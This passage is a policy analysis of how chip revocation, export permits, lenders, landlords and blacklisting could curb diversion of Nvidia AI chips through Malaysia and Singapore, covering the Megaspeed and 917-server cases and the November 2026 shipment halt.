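Ending the lease also does not take the chips out of use. Speedmatrix brought its own servers into Malaysia, so it presumably still owns them and will look for another building. If DayOne had recorded the device certificates before the servers left, the next landlord could at least have found out where they came from.

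The evidence about Megaspeed varies a lot in strength:

| Point | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia approved the company within four days | Bloomberg | Press report |
| The company diverted chips to China | US investigation | Unproven allegation |
| Blackwell hardware was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to the company | Loan filings that Bloomberg reviewed | Documented, but its route is unknown |
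| The company belongs on the Entity List | US Commerce Department | Official decision, not a court finding |
| DayOne is ending its unit's lease | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Press report that Reuters had not verified |

### Malaysia's controls on chips

Until July 2025, Malaysia, for example, had few controls on AI chips. Companies could import them without a licence and re-export American ones without a special permit. They also didn't have to disclose who used their data centres.

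Since then, companies have needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, re-export or tranship high-performance US chips. The trade ministry, MITI, described the rule in a 13 November statement reported in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Giving customs officers false information about such goods is a serious offence. But importing the chips still requires no permit, and data centres don't have to name their end users, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

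If the smuggled $300,000 server were in Kuala Lumpur, a neocloud could probably run it without breaking any Malaysian rule specific to AI chips, even after Nvidia had revoked it. The neocloud would need a permit only to send the server abroad. It might still be breaking US law, but MITI says Malaysia does not enforce export controls that other countries impose on their own, though the ministry expects companies to take those controls into account when they trade internationally.

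The government's position on Speedmatrix changed within days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the company was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry, MITI, denied that it had ever cleared the company and said it was working with customs to find out whether imported chips had left the country. It described its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant as routine monitoring. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament about a wider review of chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

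The export permit application would be a natural point for MITI to check the status of chips. It could ask applicants for each chip's device certificate and query it, at almost no cost. Smugglers do not apply for permits, so Malaysia would catch more by recording certificates when chips arrive. An inspector could then ask to see the same chips a year later.

### Singapore and the 917 servers

Singapore has relied on its laws against fraud and money laundering. Its investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination.

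*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that three executives of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the end user of servers it was buying. Another man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them to others. If that is true, his cover story described a business much like a neocloud. A supplier that hears such a story should ask where the servers will be and attest them once they are there.

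On 13 November 2026, police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Shi was a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, and the two companies together acquired 917 servers from Aperia International. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the 41 purchases from May 2024 to February 2025. Shi faces 41 charges, each with a maximum of ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Prosecutors have also charged six companies. No court appears to have ruled on any of these allegations yet.

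The charges against Shi could matter to clouds that buy used servers. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud. If the courts accept that approach, a Singapore cloud that bought a server after Nvidia revoked it for diversion might face a similar accusation, provided someone had lied to obtain the server. Singapore does not otherwise appear to require data centres to check where their chips came from.

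Most chips that Singapore companies buy never enter the country. In February 2025 a minister said that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, although companies there were billed for far more. Singapore therefore has more power than Malaysia over the companies and their paperwork, but less over the hardware.

Singapore has offered the United States more help since the November rule. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the US check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The government is also reviewing its rules on illegal trade and is still investigating Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

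### Clouds inside China

Revocation would have much less effect on a cloud in Shanghai. If Nvidia revoked the 72 chips in the GB300 rack, the rack would keep working, and customers in China could still rent it. The filings show where the hardware was but not who used it, so they do not prove that anyone was renting it out. Some clouds in China probably rent out restricted chips, since smugglers have taken so many there.

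A cloud in Malaysia depends on outsiders in ways that a cloud in China mostly doesn't:

| What the cloud needs | Neocloud in Malaysia | Cloud in China with smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia chips | Lawful supply, if the exporter gets a US licence | Smugglers for the most powerful chips |
| Loans | Banks that fear US action | Local lenders, some of which have accepted Blackwell hardware as security |
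| Premises | A landlord that may have foreign lenders or investors | A local landlord |
| Customers | Chinese companies and others | Mostly Chinese companies |

Neither lender in the Shanghai case seems to have treated the hardware's doubtful export history as a reason not to lend. One was a bank, and the other was a leasing company wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency. Revocation could still lower the chips' resale price abroad, and it would make Nvidia's attestation fail for any customer who wanted confidential computing. But neither effect would worry a Chinese lab that trains its own models on the rack.

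### Pressure on a provider that will not check

A neocloud outside China that refuses to check whether its chips have been revoked may still need something from a company that cares about revocation. How much pressure this creates depends on what the neocloud plans to do next.

Nvidia could require a clean status report on a cloud's existing fleet before filling each new order, though this would matter only to clouds that want to buy more chips from official suppliers.

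**Partner status.** Nvidia could ask its cloud partners about the status of their chips as well as about their customers. After Megaspeed, it would also be sensible to make new partners wait, for example until an inspector has attested their first shipment on site, because four days is too short for any such check.

**Repairs and software.** About 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, by the estimate cited earlier. A cloud that could not repair or replace them would lose a quarter of its chips in three years and almost two-fifths in five. Denying repairs would therefore work slowly, and a cloud can buy smuggled spares or take parts from broken servers. But a warranty claim is one of the few times a diverted chip returns to a company that can recognise it, so manufacturers should check every returned chip. Withholding software would do less, since Nvidia lets anyone download its ordinary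 drivers.

Banks react quickly to the threat of US action. By 13 November, before the new US rule was published, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One executive said "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes lenders delaying a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients. However, a neocloud that owns its servers outright can ignore lenders.

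If Bloomberg's account is right, DayOne's decision shows that a landlord can end a large lease within weeks of a blacklisting. The threat of losing a lease is weaker where space is plentiful, and it doesn't apply to a neocloud that owns its building, as Megaspeed apparently intended to in Kota Tinggi.

Hyperscalers and Western AI labs can refuse to rent from neoclouds that hold revoked chips. But if half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, many providers there could lose every Western customer and still fill their servers. The November rule makes this harder for large providers, which need a licence to keep serving Chinese customers on that scale.

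**Blacklisting.** The Entity List is the most powerful of these measures because suppliers, banks and landlords can all look up the same name, so one listing sets off several of the other measures at once. But it applies to companies, and the people behind a listed company can register a new one. If BIS listed a company and Nvidia revoked the chips that company had diverted, the chips would still be recognisable after a successor acquired them, because a chip keeps its identity when its owner changes. Nvidia would need evidence about each chip, however, because a blacklisted company may also own lawful ones.

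These measures work best together and on ambitious companies. They have little effect on a small neocloud with old chips, no debt, its own building and Chinese customers, although such a company also cannot host many revoked servers.

### The shipment halt of November 2026

In late November, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Financial Times sources cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new US rule. Yicai Global's source, a senior industry insider, called the suspension temporary, but the Financial Times' sources did not know how long it would last. Nvidia declined to comment.

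These servers came from other companies, so Nvidia can stop deliveries even when it is not the seller. This gives it very strong leverage over any provider waiting for new hardware. But stopping deliveries is a crude measure because it applies to whole countries. A Thai cloud provider with no Chinese customers and a perfect record would have lost its delivery too.

A three-month delay can stop a neocloud project from covering its cost of capital, and Malaysian bankers expected financing delays of up to six months.

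Shares in YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, had already lost an eighth of their value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. Nobody appears to have accused YTL of diverting chips. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, which is the kind of business the new rule targets. Two sources told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project.

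A status check would be far more selective. If the 917 servers in the Singapore case held eight chips each, revoking all the chips would affect those 7,336 and their holders, without delaying new servers for anyone else. But the halt came from a rule that is mostly about customers, and revocation could not have replaced that rule.

### Objections from host countries and compliant operators

Honest operators complain that they bear the burden of other companies' misconduct. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" for the new rule, even though the 90-day period for obtaining a licence had already begun. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

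Chip checks could help provide that access. A cloud that attests its whole fleet, shows that no chip is revoked and lets an inspector compare the results with its purchase records gives BIS much better evidence than a written promise. BIS could decide such a cloud's licence applications faster, and Nvidia could release its orders first. Without such a reward, an honest operator has little reason to volunteer for another check. The damage is also uneven. A large company with sites around the world can wait much longer than a new neocloud, and the data-centre company Equinix told The Business Times that its confidence in Southeast Asia was unchanged.

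A second complaint is that the United States expects help without sharing what it knows. Malaysia said in November that it had received no formal request about Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities, who had sought data about Super Micro's servers for their own investigation, said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts. This complaint is fair and probably the easiest to address. If Nvidia or BIS published the identities of diverted chips, officials in both countries could look for them in local data centres without waiting for a diplomatic request. Investigators may want to withhold some identities from publication while a case is open, but they could share those privately.

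Host governments may also see refusal as an indirect way of imposing US law. A Malaysian cloud would be turning away hardware that Malaysian law lets it use, because an American company had revoked a certificate. The usual reply, that the cloud agrees to this in return for Nvidia's chips, is only partly convincing when Nvidia has so few rivals. It would be stronger if a Malaysian body could hear appeals from Malaysian owners and Nvidia had to respond to that body. Singapore might object less, since it has said it won't condone companies using the country to breach foreign laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

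These objections reflect how much money is at stake. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data centre investment in the first half of 2026, almost 44% of all approved investment, compared with RM1.25 billion in 2021. Thailand has approved a TikTok project worth about $25 billion. Experts cited in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) warn that the restrictions could harm the region's reputation and its plans for AI. The article also presents the restrictions as a chance to toughen oversight, which could bring back nervous lenders.

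If American chips become too troublesome, operators can buy Chinese ones. An industry expert told Yicai Global that Southeast Asian data centres might do this, although Chinese accelerators still need time to mature. The switch is unlikely to be quick, because China's leading labs still rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, particularly for the early stages of training. But each data centre that switches will depend less on Nvidia for supply, repairs and approval, so it will have less reason to refuse a revoked Nvidia chip.
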